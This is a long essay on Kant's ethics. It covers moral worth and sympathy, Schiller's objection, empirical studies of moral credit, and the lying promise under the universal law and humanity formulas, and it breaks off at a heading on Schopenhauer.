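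The last case concerns helping others. Some people are so sympathetic that they enjoy spreading happiness, with no thought of vanity or profit. Kant calls what they do right and amiable, but says it has "no true moral worth" (4:398). He then imagines such a man so overwhelmed by his own grief that other people's troubles no longer move him, though he still has the means to help. If he helps them anyway because it is his duty, his action has genuine moral worth for the first time. Kant also considers an honest man who is cold by temperament, perhaps because he bears his own sufferings patiently and expects others to do the same. By helping people from duty, this man can give himself a far higher worth than a good-natured temperament could.

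Kant can deny that an action has moral worth without finding fault with it. He compares sympathy with the love of honour, which he thinks deserves praise and encouragement when it happens to serve the common good, but not esteem. The preface gives his reason: an action that conforms to the moral law for some other reason does so in a "contingent and precarious" way (4:390). The shopkeeper's desire for profit leads him to charge fairly in a busy market, but it would lead him to overcharge at a roadside stall where no customer stopped twice. Sympathy is a kinder motive, but it also depends on circumstances, since grief can extinguish it.

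Kant does not object to the shopkeeper's profit. The shopkeeper wrongs nobody by making it and could keep it while acting from duty. Kant even thinks that a person can look after his own happiness from duty, as in his example of a man with gout, and that doing so has moral worth even though he is the one who benefits. So moral worth depends on the principle a person acts on, and a benefit to himself does not rule it out.

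Kant reads the biblical command to love one's neighbour in the same way (4:399). Nobody can command a feeling, so the command must mean helping people from duty, even people one dislikes. He calls this practical love, as opposed to love that comes from feeling.

### Schiller's joke and Kant's answer

The best-known objection to this view is a joke by the German poet and dramatist Friedrich Schiller (1759–1805). In one of his satirical epigrams, a man complains, "Gladly I serve my friends, but alas I do it with pleasure", and worries that he is not virtuous. He is told that he must try to despise his friends and then do with aversion what duty commands.

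The joke would be fair if Kant thought that an action had moral worth only when the person did not want to do it. Baxley (2010) observes that the lines capture what many readers find counterintuitive in Kant, but warns against taking them as Schiller's considered opinion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Friedrich Schiller* adds that Schiller almost certainly did not think Kant considered duty and inclination incompatible. Beiser (2005), in *Dispute with Kant*, argues that Schiller was making fun of a common misunderstanding of Kant. He cites a letter of December 1793 in which Schiller says he thinks "completely like a Kantian" on the main points of moral doctrine. Schiller writes there that only actions done from respect for the law count as moral, not those done from inclination, however refined.

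Schiller made his serious criticism in the essay "On Grace and Dignity" (1793), where he complained that Kant had contrasted duty and inclination so sharply that he seemed to preach "a dark and monkish asceticism". But he blamed Kant's presentation, not his doctrine, and even excused the presentation because he thought Kant was writing for an age that confused morality with happiness and needed a shock. He also saw that Kant had picked such bleak examples because, when inclination opposes duty, we can be sure that inclination did not produce the dutiful action.

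Schiller thought Kant still needed an account of good character, because a person might do one right action after another from duty, but always grudgingly. Schiller had a low opinion of anyone who trusted his feelings so little that he had to check them against the moral law every time. He described virtue as "an inclination to duty", which people acquire through moral education. According to Beiser, this is consistent with Kant's view of moral worth, because Schiller is describing how someone acts, not why. Two people may both visit a sick friend because it is their duty, one resentfully and the other happily. *Schiller and Kant on Grace and Beauty* also denies that Schiller was attacking Kant, but takes the harmony of duty and inclination to be an aesthetic requirement, which has to give way when the two conflict.

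Kant replied in a long footnote to the second edition of the *Religion* (6:23–24n). He praised the essay and said that he and Schiller agreed on the most important principles. He refused to include grace in the concept of duty itself, because duty involves constraint and grace is freedom from constraint. But he conceded that a cheerful heart in doing one's duty is a sign of a truly virtuous disposition, while a fearful and dejected one suggests "a hidden hatred of the law". So the man in the epigram has no reason to worry about enjoying his friends' company, and if anything his pleasure counts in his favour.

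Beiser finds this answer ambivalent, because Kant seems both to forbid and to allow an inclination to duty. He thinks Kant had the means to resolve the difficulty, and points to the preface to the Doctrine of Virtue (6:377–378). There Kant distinguishes ordinary pleasure, which can come before any thought of the moral law, from a moral pleasure that a person feels only after acting for the law's sake. This moral pleasure is a real benefit, but a person cannot do his duty merely to get it, because he will feel it only if he acted for a different reason.

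### Whether inclination may be present

Kant's reply to Schiller allows people to enjoy doing their duty. It leaves open whether an action keeps its moral worth when affection or sympathy also draws the person towards it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that many readers take Kant to hold that it does not, and that they find his view least plausible in cases involving friends and family.

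Barbara Herman, Marcia Baron and Allen Wood have all defended Kant on this point. On their reading, he treats the cases somewhat like an experiment, removing one motive to see whether the other is enough to produce the action. The text partly supports this reading. Before his grief, the sympathetic man acts from sympathy alone. Kant never describes a man who feels sympathy but acts from duty, so he never says that such a man's action lacks moral worth. But his wording invites the misunderstanding, because he stresses that the grieving man acts "without any inclination".

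If both motives may be present, we need to know how strong the motive of duty has to be. In a 1979 paper, Richard Henson distinguished two ways of giving credit. One resembles a medal for bravery, which a person earns by overcoming opposition. The other resembles a report that a soldier is fit for service, and requires only that the motive of duty would have been enough on its own. Herman thought this second standard was still too weak. A shopkeeper's sense of duty might be enough today only because he has to give up so little to be fair, and then his honesty would still depend on luck. She argued that we should look at the motive a person actually acts on. Someone may feel sympathy without making it his reason, just as a judge may like a defendant without acquitting him for that.

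Herman thinks a person who acts from sympathy alone lacks a concern for whether the action is right. In her best-known example, a kind person sees someone struggling late at night with a heavy load at the back door of an art museum and immediately wants to help. The same feeling that leads him to do right on other occasions would here make him an accomplice to a theft.

Baron argues that this concern usually stays in the background. A woman may visit her friend simply because she is fond of him, but her commitment to duty would stop her if she had promised to be somewhere else. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, someone with a good will can have various feelings and even cultivate some to help resist temptation. Wood goes further and suggests that the sympathetic man may have had a good will all along, but had no need to act from duty before his grief. On the encyclopedia's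 stricter reading of the passage, actions done from sympathy do not express a good will.

This defence answers Schiller's joke. It also fits Kant's later remarks about cheerfulness better than the idea that duty has to hurt does. But it does not change his verdict on the man who helps people only because he feels for them.

### Acting for the right reasons

Some recent philosophers think this verdict is the real mistake. Nomy Arpaly, in *Unprincipled Virtue* (2003), discusses Huckleberry Finn, the boy in Mark Twain's novel who helps Jim escape from slavery. Huck has grown up believing that helping a slave escape is stealing. When he gets the chance to hand Jim over, he finds he cannot do it and blames himself for being weak. He does the right thing while thinking it wrong, so he cannot be acting from duty. Arpaly thinks he still deserves credit, because he has come to see Jim as a person,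 and it is right to help Jim because he is a person. On her account, a right action has moral worth when someone does it for the reasons that make it right.

Julia Markovits defended a similar view in *Acting for the Right Reasons* (2010). She pointed out that an action's rightness is not normally part of what makes it right. Pulling a child out of a pond is right because the child will otherwise drown, so a rescuer who thinks only about the child is thinking about what makes the rescue right.

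On this view the shopkeeper still earns no credit, because profit is not what makes a fair price right. The sympathetic man acts for the right reason if he helps people because they need help. But Kant says that such people delight in the contentment of others "insofar as it is their own work", which suggests that they partly enjoy their own role as benefactors. Arpaly could agree with Kant about a man like that and still disagree with him about many other kind people.

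Kantians can answer with the museum case, in which the kind man's sympathy would have led him to do wrong. Markovits replies that what a person would have done in other circumstances does not settle what he deserves for what he did. Suppose a man risks his life to rescue strangers, but would have left them if his dog had needed him. His devotion to the dog is a defect, but it does not seem to cancel the credit for the rescue. Other critics have tried to show that the problem of luck remains. Paulina Sliwa argued in 2016 that moral worth requires knowing that the action is right, and Huck lacks this knowledge. Zoë Johnson King argued in 2020 that someone who isn't trying to do the right thing does it only by accident, even if he is moved by the features that make it right.

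These replies give good reasons for wanting people to care about right and wrong as such, but less convincing reasons for giving Huck no credit at all. His case is also awkward for Kant in particular, because Huck responds to Jim's humanity, which Kant thinks we have to respect, without recognising it as the basis of a duty. A reader who starts from the humanity formula therefore has some reason to side with Arpaly against Kant's account of moral worth.

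### What people give credit for

Kant says he is only clarifying a concept that people with a healthy understanding already have (4:397). It is therefore fair to ask whether they give credit in the way he describes, and psychologists have run relevant experiments.

In *When the Spirit Is Willing, but the Flesh Is Weak*, Starmans and Bloom (2016) studied how children and adults judge people who do right easily and people who first have to overcome a temptation. The Association for Psychological Science's *Adults Value Overcoming Temptation, Kids Value Moral Purity* describes their first experiment, with 65 children aged three to five and 61 adults. Participants heard about two children who each kept a promise to tidy something up, one easily and the other despite partly wanting to break it. They were then asked to give one of the two a prize for doing something good. Among the child participants,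 78% chose the child who felt no temptation, while 69% of the adults chose the one who did. The same difference appeared in later experiments about helping a sibling and lying to a parent.

In those stories the tempted child also wanted to do the right thing. *When it's not easy to do the right thing* (Zhao and Kushnir, 2022) used stories without that wish. For example, a girl wants to go outside and play but helps her brother anyway. In the first study, of 112 children and 92 adults, the adults preferred the character who gave something up in about 75% of their answers. Eight- and nine-year-olds did so in 71%, and the youngest children in 27%. In a second study, adults preferred the character who gave up something she wanted to do in 80% of their answers, and the character whose help took physical effort, such as climbing the stairs to fetch a ball, in 87%.

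Zhao and Kushnir also asked participants how much each character wanted to do the right thing. On a scale from 0 to 2, the adults in the first study gave an average of 0.74 to the character who made the sacrifice and 1.42 to the other. They gave more credit to the character they thought wanted to do right less. Zhao and Kushnir conclude that people think an obligation can lead someone to act directly, without first producing a desire. This is close to Kant's idea of acting from duty, and it somewhat supports his claim to be describing ordinary thought.

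Kant's treatment of sympathy matches people's judgments less well. In one of six studies in *Selfish or Selfless?* (Barasch, Levine and colleagues, 2014), 351 people read about an invented donor who had watched a video about hungry children and then given $5. Some read that a sensor on the donor's skin had measured strong sympathy, and others read that it had measured weak sympathy. On a seven-point scale of moral character, they rated the more sympathetic donor 5.54 and the less sympathetic one 4.76, although both had given the same amount. So people do not seem to share Kant's view that a cold man's help can have more worth than a warm-hearted man's. In another study, however, people who felt strong distress at the video but kept their money were rated hardly better than those who felt little and kept it.

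The last of the six studies most resembles the shopkeeper example. In it, 276 people read about a man named Jeff who gives money to a soup kitchen. Some read that he expected a particular benefit, and others read that he did not.

| Possible benefit to Jeff | Moral character if he expected it | Moral character if he did not |
|---|---|---|
| A tax break | 5.33 | 6.16 |
| His name in the local newspaper | 5.04 | 6.24 |
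| Feeling happy | 6.04 | 5.66 |

The figures for the tax break and the newspaper fit Kant's view, since Jeff gets less credit for the same donation when he stands to gain from it. The figures for happiness don't fit, because Kant puts sympathy on the same footing as the love of honour, while these readers marked Jeff down for expecting publicity and up for expecting to feel happy. Barasch and colleagues attribute this to people taking such feelings as a sign of genuine concern for others. In a conference version of the work, Barasch, Small and colleagues mention an exception for givers who say they gave in order to feel good. People apparently accept that a generous person will benefit from his generosity, provided he didn't give for the sake of that benefit.

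*Type and amount of help as predictors for impression of helpers* cites a more direct comparison from earlier research, in which people thought less highly of helpers who acted from a sense of obligation than of those who acted from emotion, especially when helping required little sacrifice.

None of these results refutes Kant. Barasch and colleagues used a scale that combined words such as "moral" and "pure" with words such as "nice", and Kant agrees that sympathetic people are nice. Nobody asked the participants about esteem in his sense, or showed them the same man before and after his grief. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that Kant wants to analyse the judgements that people would accept after proper reflection, which a quick online survey may not reveal. But the results make it difficult to present his ranking as plain common sense. Adults seem to give credit both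 for overcoming temptation and for caring about other people, and the second fits Arpaly's account better than Kant's.

### Why the appeal lies in the imperative

Even if Kant is wrong about the sympathetic man, the shopkeeper ought to charge the child a fair price, whether from honesty, greed or affection. The contrast between duty and inclination can help us judge the shopkeeper once we know what his duty is, but it doesn't explain why overcharging would be wrong. We need a principle to explain that, and the humanity formula supplies one, since a trader who overcharges a trusting child exploits her ignorance and uses her merely as a means.

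Philosophers who disagree with Kant about duty can also accept that motives affect how much credit a person deserves. John Stuart Mill thought that right actions are those that promote happiness. In *Utilitarianism* (1861), he wrote that someone who saves a drowning man does what is right even if he hopes to be paid for it, but that the motive matters to the worth of the agent. One can therefore separate the rightness of an action from the worth of the person without accepting Kant's ethics, though accepting the categorical imperative commits one to much of it.

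This may explain why the humanity formula attracts most of Kant's admirers, if the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy is right that it does. The encyclopedia offers this as a judgement and cites no survey. Parfit similarly calls the formula the best loved of Kant's principles in *On What Matters* (2011). Kant relied on it heavily in his later work. Some philosophers, including Herman and Baron, do find the motive of duty valuable in its own right. But much of their work answers complaints about it, and Baron called her book *Kantian Ethics Almost Without Apology*.

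The two subjects overlap, because Kant tests maxims, and a maxim includes the person's end. If the shopkeeper's maxim is to charge everyone the same in order to keep his customers, he can will that all traders act on it, so it is permissible even though it has no moral content. But if his underlying maxim is to charge whatever brings in the most money, it would lead him to cheat the child whenever it was safe. We can criticise that maxim even on days when he charges fair prices and his customers receive everything he owes them.

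A more serious objection is that Kant reaches his first statement of the universal law formula through these cases (4:399–402). He infers from them that the worth of an action done from duty lies in its maxim, not in anything the person hopes to bring about. He says that other causes could have produced the same results, including the happiness of other people, without any rational will. A person who acts from duty must then act out of respect for the law. Kant describes this respect as the thought of a worth "that infringes on my self-love" (4:401n), and he moves directly from it to the universal law formula (4:402).

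For Kant, then, the shopkeeper and the grieving man are part of the argument for the imperative. But a reader who rejects his verdict on sympathy can still accept the imperative. The argument from the cases has the same gap as the later derivation from the concept of an unconditional command, and neither that derivation nor the argument for the humanity formula depends on the three cases. The cases do support the more modest claim that if a shopkeeper ought to deal honestly even at the roadside stall, where honesty would lose him money, then his profit cannot be the reason he ought to do so in town.

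## The lying promise and the universal law test

The shopkeeper could do his duty and make money at the same time, but the man in Kant's best-known example may have to choose between the two. He needs money and knows that he will never be able to repay a loan, but also that nobody will lend to him unless he promises to repay it by a fixed date. Kant discusses this kind of lying promise three times in the *Groundwork for the Metaphysics of Morals*, first in everyday terms (4:402–403), then under the universal law formula (4:422) and finally under the humanity formula (4:429–430).

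### Prudence and duty

Kant has the borrower distinguish whether a lying promise is prudent from whether it is right. He admits that it may often be prudent. The lie would get the man out of trouble today, although it might cause him worse trouble later, since losing people's trust could harm him more than the loan helps him. Because he cannot foresee all this, his safest policy might be never to make a promise he does not mean to keep. But then he would be honest only because he was worried about the consequences, and Kant points out that dropping the policy could sometimes benefit him greatly. In the second discussion Kant even allows that the lie might be compatible with the man's "entire future welfare", and says that the question is still whether it is right.

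Fear of ruining his credit is therefore the wrong reason for a borrower not to lie. It gives him no reason to be honest with a lender who will never be able to expose him. It also concerns the liar's own loss, even though the lender is the one with a complaint.

The man would have to know a good deal about the world to work out what is prudent. Kant thinks he needs hardly any such knowledge to work out what is right, because he only has to ask whether he could will his maxim as a universal law (4:403). But Kant's first answer sounds like another appeal to prudence. If everyone lied in this way, he says, other people would not believe the man's promises, or would pay him back "in the same coin". John Stuart Mill complained in *Utilitarianism* that Kant never finds a real contradiction in such cases, and shows only that nobody would choose to put up with the results of everyone behaving this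 way.

Kant uses an imagined world, where everyone acts on the borrower's maxim, to find out whether the man's policy could be everyone's policy. The borrower is not predicting what will happen if he lies. Trust in promises collapses only in the imagined world, and he may know that one more lie will not destroy it in the real one. Because the collapse will never harm him, it gives him no prudential reason to be honest. He is therefore not consulting his own interest on a larger scale, as he would be if Mill were right.

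### The test step by step

Kant does not set out a formal procedure, but his discussion of the borrower suggests these steps:

1. The borrower states the maxim he would be acting on: "When I believe I am short of money, I will borrow some and promise to repay it, although I know I never will, in order to get the money."
2. He turns the maxim into a law for everyone. All people who believe they are short of money now borrow on promises that they know they will not keep.
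3. He imagines a world in which this law holds and everyone knows that it does, and he asks whether he can think of it without contradiction. He finds that he cannot. Lenders there would laugh at a promise to repay, so nobody could get money by making one.
4. If he could think of such a world, he would also have to ask whether he could will it.

The borrower's maxim fails at step 3. Philosophers now call this kind of failure a contradiction in conception, and a failure at step 4 a contradiction in the will. Kant's example of the second kind is the refusal to help people in need. Kant does not use these labels, but they match his division between breaches of perfect and imperfect duty (4:424). If Kant is right, the borrower may not make an exception for himself, however badly he needs the money.

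Step 3 relies on an easily missed assumption that everyone knows the law. Kleingeld (2017), in *Contradiction and Kant's Formula of Universal Law*, finds this assumption stated in Kant's lectures on natural law. It makes the failure immediate, because a person cannot make a genuine promise if he and the other party both know that he will not keep it. Otherwise, the borrower would have to guess that people will gradually stop trusting one another after many disappointments.

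Kant observes that people who break a duty do not really want everyone to act on their maxim (4:424). They want the opposite principle to remain in force for people in general, but make an exception for themselves to satisfy their own inclination, perhaps "only for this once". The borrower's lie works only if other borrowers usually tell the truth. Kant does not object to his wanting money, or to his borrowing it for his own benefit. Someone who borrows the same sum for the same purpose, and means to repay it, could will that everyone in his position do the same. The dishonest borrower's self-interest matters morally when he claims a permission that he cannot extend to everyone else.

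### What contradicts what

Kant says that the borrower's maxim would "contradict itself" as a universal law, but he does not explain exactly what contradicts what. Korsgaard (1985), in *Kant's Formula of Universal Law*, distinguishes three readings and suggests that Kant may not have noticed the differences between them.

On the logical reading, the world the borrower tries to imagine is impossible. In that world, everyone who is short of money makes promises to repay, but there are no such promises, because nobody accepts them any more. It is like imagining that everyone votes in a country that holds no elections. The contradiction arises because promising is a practice that exists only as long as people generally follow its rules.

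The logical reading has difficulty ruling out violence. Korsgaard imagines a parent whose maxim is to kill babies that cry more than average at night, in order to get enough sleep. This would be a horrible law, but people could live under it, since killing does not depend on a practice that would disappear if everyone did it. The philosopher Paul Dietrichson, who had raised a similar case, thought the maxim could still fail at step 4. Korsgaard objects that Kant associates step 4 with duties that allow some latitude, unlike the duty not to kill a child.

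The teleological reading, defended mainly by the Kant scholar H. J. Paton, starts from natural purposes. Promises serve to create trust, which they could not do if everyone made false ones. Paton thinks the borrower should ask whether a will that aimed at a systematic harmony of human purposes could accept his maxim as a law. But Paton then has to assume that this harmony requires promises, and the borrower has not committed himself to this. He wants money and may not care whether people trust one another.

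Korsgaard prefers a practical reading, on which the borrower defeats his own purpose. His plan rests on a hypothetical imperative: if you want ready cash, make a false promise. In a world where everyone acted on his maxim, this advice would be useless, because false promises would no longer bring in cash. He plans to get the money by lying while willing a world in which lying will not get it for him. For Kant, willing an end includes willing the necessary means, so Korsgaard thinks we can call this a practical contradiction.

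Her reading explains what the borrower has in common with other cheats. If every applicant cheated in an entrance examination, the school would stop using examinations to choose its students, so cheating could never be the normal way to get in. Both plans work only because most people do not follow them. The reading also explains how Kant can begin with the borrower's own purpose without appealing to his interest. Kant takes the borrower's wish for money as given and tests whether his way of getting it could work for everyone with the same wish, not whether he would be better off being honest.

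Kleingeld thinks that all these readings neglect a phrase in the formula. Kant tells us to act only on a maxim that we can *at the same time* will as a universal law, and most summaries leave out the italicised words. She takes them to mean that a person must be able to will both that he acts on the maxim himself and that it becomes a universal law. The borrower wills to get money by a false promise. If he also wills his maxim as a law, he wills a world in which nobody can get money that way, himself included. She compares him to someone who wills to eat chocolate and also wills that nobody eat it. This is an ordinary contradiction, so we do not need a special practical sense of "contradiction". As evidence, she cites notes from the 1760s in which Kant says that he wills theft from a private point of view and rejects it from a public one (20:161).

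Kleingeld calls this a volitional self-contradiction. Jens Timmermann rejected her account in 2018 and sided with Korsgaard. Kleingeld reports his argument as follows. The borrower has to picture himself as a member of the imagined world, so the contradiction must arise there, when he carries his maxim into that world and discovers that it no longer serves him. Kleingeld answers that Kant addresses the formula to the person deciding what to do, not to an imagined copy of him. For the lying promise, there is also no coherent world for the copy to enter. If the maxim were already a law there, it would make no sense for the copy to ask whether he could will it to become one.

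Timmermann also suggested that the conflict Kleingeld describes occurs in the will of a person who actually does wrong. Kleingeld denies this, because a liar does not will that everyone lie. He wills that he lie and that other people keep their word, which is unfair but consistent. The contradiction would arise only if he also tried to will his maxim as a law, which he discovers when he reflects on it. Her answer fits Kant's remark that people who break a duty make an exception for themselves.

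Other critics think her contradiction comes too late to matter. Mark Timmons, following Samuel Kahn, objects that the maxim has already failed once we see that it could not be a law. Walschots (2023), in *The Volitional Self-Contradiction Interpretation of Kant's Formula of Universal Law*, argues similarly that the borrower's first mistake is trying to will an incoherent law. He also doubts that someone who tries to will an impossible law must end up willing the opposite of his maxim, since that person may simply fail to will any law.

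Kleingeld (2023), in *A Defense and Development of the Volitional Self-Contradiction Interpretation*, replies with an analogy. A learner who cannot start the engine never gets to drive, but he still fails the driving test, not a separate test of starting engines. In the same way, a maxim that could not be a law fails the one requirement Kant states, that we be able to will it as a law while acting on it. The analogy shows that her reading can accommodate a failure at step 3. It does less to answer Walschots's doubt, since the learner's inability to start the engine already explains why he failed. The disagreement matters little for the lying promise, which is wrong on every reading, but it matters more for maxims that involve violence or a refusal to help.

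### Hegel and the unprovable deposit

In the *Critique of Practical Reason* (5:27), Kant describes a man whose maxim is to increase his wealth by every safe means. Someone left a deposit with him and died without leaving any record of it. The man can keep the money without risk to his reputation, so nobody could argue that honesty is in his interest. Kant asks whether there could be a law allowing everyone to deny a deposit that nobody can prove. He answers that such a law would destroy itself, because there would be no deposits. People might still hand over money in return for a receipt, but they would not leave it without a record, as the dead man did.

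The German philosopher G. W. F. Hegel (1770–1831) objected in an essay of 1803 that a world without deposits contains no contradiction. A contradiction arises only if we assume that there ought to be deposits, which in turn assumes that there ought to be property. Hegel thought that the interesting question was why there should be property at all, and that Kant had not answered it. He generalized the objection in the *Philosophy of Right* (1821, §135), where he said that a contradiction must be with a principle that one already accepts. If so, the universal law formula is empty, because it could show that theft is wrong only to people who already believed in property. Kleingeld notes that another critic, G. A. Tittel, had made a similar complaint in 1786, a year after the *Groundwork* appeared.

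Korsgaard and Kleingeld both reply that Hegel looks for the contradiction in the wrong place. A world without deposits is coherent, but the man contradicts himself when he wants to profit from a deposit and also wills a law under which nobody would have left one with him. Korsgaard points out that this man wants deposits to exist, because he is using one to get rich, so Kant does not have to assume that everyone does. On Kleingeld's account, too, the man's maxim conflicts only with the same maxim as a universal law, so the argument does not have to assume any further value.

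This is a good answer to the charge of emptiness, because it shows that the formula can rule out some maxims without assuming that property is valuable. But it covers only people who take advantage of a practice they need. Suppose someone makes lying promises to moneylenders in order to end moneylending. If everyone joined in, lenders would go out of business and he would achieve his purpose. On Korsgaard's reading, his maxim therefore passes step 3, even though he deceives each lender just as the ordinary borrower does. Hegel's question about property also needs a separate answer. Kant offers one in the *Metaphysics of Morals* (6:246), where, as Korsgaard summarises it, he argues that we need secure possession of certain goods in order to use them.

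### How to describe a maxim

Hegel objected that the formula rules out nothing, while the British philosopher F. H. Bradley (1846–1924) objected that it rules out too much. If everyone helped the poor, Bradley argued, there would soon be no poor people left, so the maxim of helping them would contradict itself. Korsgaard can easily reply that the purpose of helping poor people is to relieve their poverty, and a world without poverty fully achieves that purpose.

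Other innocent maxims are harder to defend. Suppose a man shops on Tuesday mornings to avoid the crowds. If everyone who wanted to avoid the crowds did the same, the shop would be packed and his plan would fail. He wrongs nobody, but his plan, like the lying borrower's, works only because most people do something else.

A defender of the test could say that this man's real maxim is to shop whenever the shop is quiet. If everyone tried to do that, customers would spread themselves over the week and could all avoid the worst of the crowds, so the maxim passes. This is probably also the more accurate description, since he would change his day if Tuesdays became busy. But the defender has to arrive at it by asking what the man is trying to do. If she chooses it because she already knows that shopping on Tuesdays is harmless, she has learned nothing from the test.

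A dishonest person can exploit the same flexibility. The borrower might describe his maxim as "I will borrow 340 euros from Anna Weber on 9 March on a promise that I will not keep, in order to mend my roof." Described this way, the lie passes the test, because hardly anyone will ever be in this position, and people could still trust promises in general if everyone who was in it lied.

Kantians answer that a maxim is the principle a person really acts on. The borrower would have lied just as readily to a different lender on 10 March, so the name and the date play no part in his reasoning, and he cannot add them to his maxim to get the result he wants. Korsgaard makes a related point about Dietrichson's original example, in which a mother resolves to kill her baby if it weighs less than six pounds. A properly stated maxim has to include the agent's reason, and the baby's weight is not by itself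 recognisable as a reason for killing it.

This answer deals with irrelevant details, but sometimes a narrow detail is what makes a lie attractive. Imagine a borrower who lies only to people who will forget the loan because their memories are poor. He would not dare to lie to anyone else, so this condition belongs in his maxim. If everyone acted on it, most lenders would have no reason to stop believing promises, and the forgetful ones might never learn to be careful. A Kantian could insist that everyone in the imagined world knows the law, so that even forgetful lenders would refuse. The verdict then depends on how much we suppose the victims could know and remember, which seems to have little to do with why it is wrong to cheat them.

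Violent maxims can pass the test even when we describe them accurately. Korsgaard tries to rule out some of them by looking at what the agent wants. Someone who kills a rival to get a job wants to keep the job and enjoy it. If killing were the normal way of getting jobs, he would be the next victim, so his purpose would fail. She admits that this argument does not apply to someone who kills out of hatred or for revenge, because he may want nothing beyond his victim's death.

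Kleingeld adds a maxim with a better purpose, to use a few people without their consent whenever this will save a larger number. Under such a law, surgeons would secretly kill healthy passers-by and give their organs to several dying patients. More people would survive, so universal action on the maxim would serve its purpose, and on Korsgaard's reading it seems to pass. Kleingeld thinks her own account can exclude it, because every rational person wills the means to his present and future ends and cannot also will that others may kill him without his consent. But each person in that world would be more likely to need an organ than to be killed for one, so someone who cared about achieving his ends might prefer to live there. It is therefore doubtful that the contradiction is as clear as she suggests.

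### Whether the formula can decide cases

In *The Practical Significance of Kant's Categorical Imperative*, Bagnoli (2021) reports an "overwhelming consensus" that the universal law formula fails as a procedure for sorting right actions from wrong ones. Some innocent maxims fail the test and some wrongful ones pass it, which suggests that passing is neither necessary nor sufficient for an action to be right. She also mentions the objection that nobody could test every maxim a person might act on.

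Philosophers disagree about how to respond. Some, like Korsgaard, look for a better account of the contradiction. Barbara Herman thinks people need "rules of moral salience" to pick out the morally important features of a situation before they apply the test. A borrower who has learned such rules knows that he must mention the deception in his maxim and can leave out the date. This helps with the problem of description, but it means that much of his moral knowledge does not come from the test. Others use the humanity formula to supply the content that the universal law formula lacks. Still others reply that the universal law formula applies to general maxims, and that critics are wrong to expect it to pick out particular acts. Bagnoli thinks each of these defences leaves out part of the role Kant gives to universality.

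Bagnoli argues that Kant's principle gives people a way to justify moral judgements and to govern themselves, and that critics are wrong to expect a decision procedure from it. In its most ambitious form, such a procedure would give a verdict on every action, however specific, without help from any other principle. Bagnoli traces the idea to decision theory, which tries to guide people's choices whatever their preferences and values. She cites the American philosopher John Rawls, who spoke of a "CI-procedure" but denied that it was an algorithm, and said that people could use it only if they already shared a capacity for moral judgement.

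The *Groundwork* supports this, since Kant compares the principle to a compass there and says it teaches ordinary people nothing new (4:404). But he also says that asking whether one could will the maxim as a law is the "shortest and least deceptive way" to find out whether a lying promise is right (4:403), so he evidently expected the test to settle at least some cases. Korsgaard's more limited claim seems the safest. She thinks the formula works best against the temptation to make oneself an exception, as people do when they are selfish, mean or ready to take advantage of others, and that this is the kind of wrongdoing that tempts most people in everyday life. The lying promise is a clear example of it, unlike murder out of hatred.

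### What the lender cannot agree to

Under the humanity formula, Kant says that the borrower uses the lender merely as a means, because the lender cannot possibly agree to being treated this way and so cannot "contain in himself the end of this action" (4:429–430). This argument does not require imagining a world in which everyone makes lying promises.

If the lender knew the truth, he might be happy to give the borrower the money as a present. But he cannot agree to the borrower's plan, which is to take the money while pretending that it is a loan. Once he knows about the plan, he can refuse or make a gift, but he can no longer be deceived into making a loan. He is in the same position as the taxi driver whose passenger intends to run off without paying. In a note on this passage, Wood adds that a promise, as Kant understands it, involves a "united will" of the two parties (6:272). Here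 the lender wills a loan and the borrower does not intend to repay one, so they do not will the same transaction.

The deception therefore matters more than whether the lender would like the outcome. In a footnote, Kant distinguishes his principle from the rule that we should not do to others what we would not want done to ourselves (4:430n). A criminal could use that rule against the judge who sentences him, since the judge would not want to go to prison either. An honest borrower who unexpectedly loses his job and cannot repay disappoints his lender, but he did not deceive the lender when he made the promise. A poker player who bluffs deceives his opponents, but they have agreed to a game that allows bluffing.

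This account avoids several of the difficulties with the universal law test. The borrower cannot improve his case by adding Anna Weber or 9 March to his maxim, because he still deceives her. The borrower who preys on forgetful people uses them merely as means, and so does the one who lies to moneylenders to ruin them. Kant thinks the wrong is even more obvious when someone attacks another person's freedom or property, so violence, which was a hard case for the universal law test, is one of the clearest cases here. It is still hard to say in general when a person can share someone else's end, but we can judge the lying promise without settling that, because the plan works only if the lender does not know about it.

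The two formulas also support each other in this case. Korsgaard observes that if a lie works only because other people are honest, the liar is using their honesty. The universal law test can reveal that he depends on this honesty, and the humanity formula explains why exploiting it wrongs the lender.

Kant relied less on universalizing in the later Doctrine of Virtue. By Wood's count, it supports only the duty of beneficence, or helping others, while fifteen duties rest on humanity. Wood explains in his notes to the *Groundwork for the Metaphysics of Morals* that we can assume every rational being pursues his own happiness and therefore wants other people's help, so the formula can require everyone to adopt this maxim in a form that others could share (6:453). No other duty has a starting point of this kind. In the other cases, Wood argues, the test can only disqualify particular maxims.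 It can show that the borrower may not act on the maxim he has stated, but it can't establish a general duty to keep promises.

By 1797 Kant no longer used the test to explain why promises bind. In the *Metaphysics of Morals* he discussed promises under legally enforceable rights, and denied that anyone could or needed to prove that we ought to keep them (6:273). He treated the ethics of lying under duties to oneself, because a liar uses his own power to communicate as a mere means (6:429). On this later view, a borrower who lies for his own advantage wrongs himself as well as the lender.

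## The refusal to help and the charge of self-interest

Unlike the lying borrower, who exploits other people's honesty, the man in Kant's fourth example exploits nobody (4:423). His life is going well, and he sees others struggling with hardships he could easily relieve. He thinks each person should be as happy as heaven wills or as they can make themselves. He will take nothing from others and not even envy them, but he does not want to help them.

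Kant admits in the *Groundwork for the Metaphysics of Morals* that the human race could survive if everyone thought like the man who refuses to help. He says it would do better than it does now, when people chatter about sympathy and sometimes practise it, but also cheat each other whenever they can. Kleingeld notes that Kant seems to imagine a world of adults, since children would die without help. The man's maxim, unlike the borrower's, can therefore be thought of as a universal law, and it fails only because willing it as one involves a contradiction. Kant's reason is that the man may one day need other people's love and sympathy, and if his maxim were a law, he would have robbed himself of all hope of the help he wishes for.

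In *The Metaphysics of Morals*, Kant gives a similar argument (6:453). Everyone in need wishes for help. But if a man announced that he would never help others in return, they would refuse him too, or would at least be entitled to. Kant concludes that the selfish maxim conflicts with itself, and that we have a duty to help people in need according to our means, for the sake of their happiness and without hoping for anything back. The duty is imperfect. In the words of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it requires us to help others "sometimes and to some extent".

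### Schopenhauer's charge

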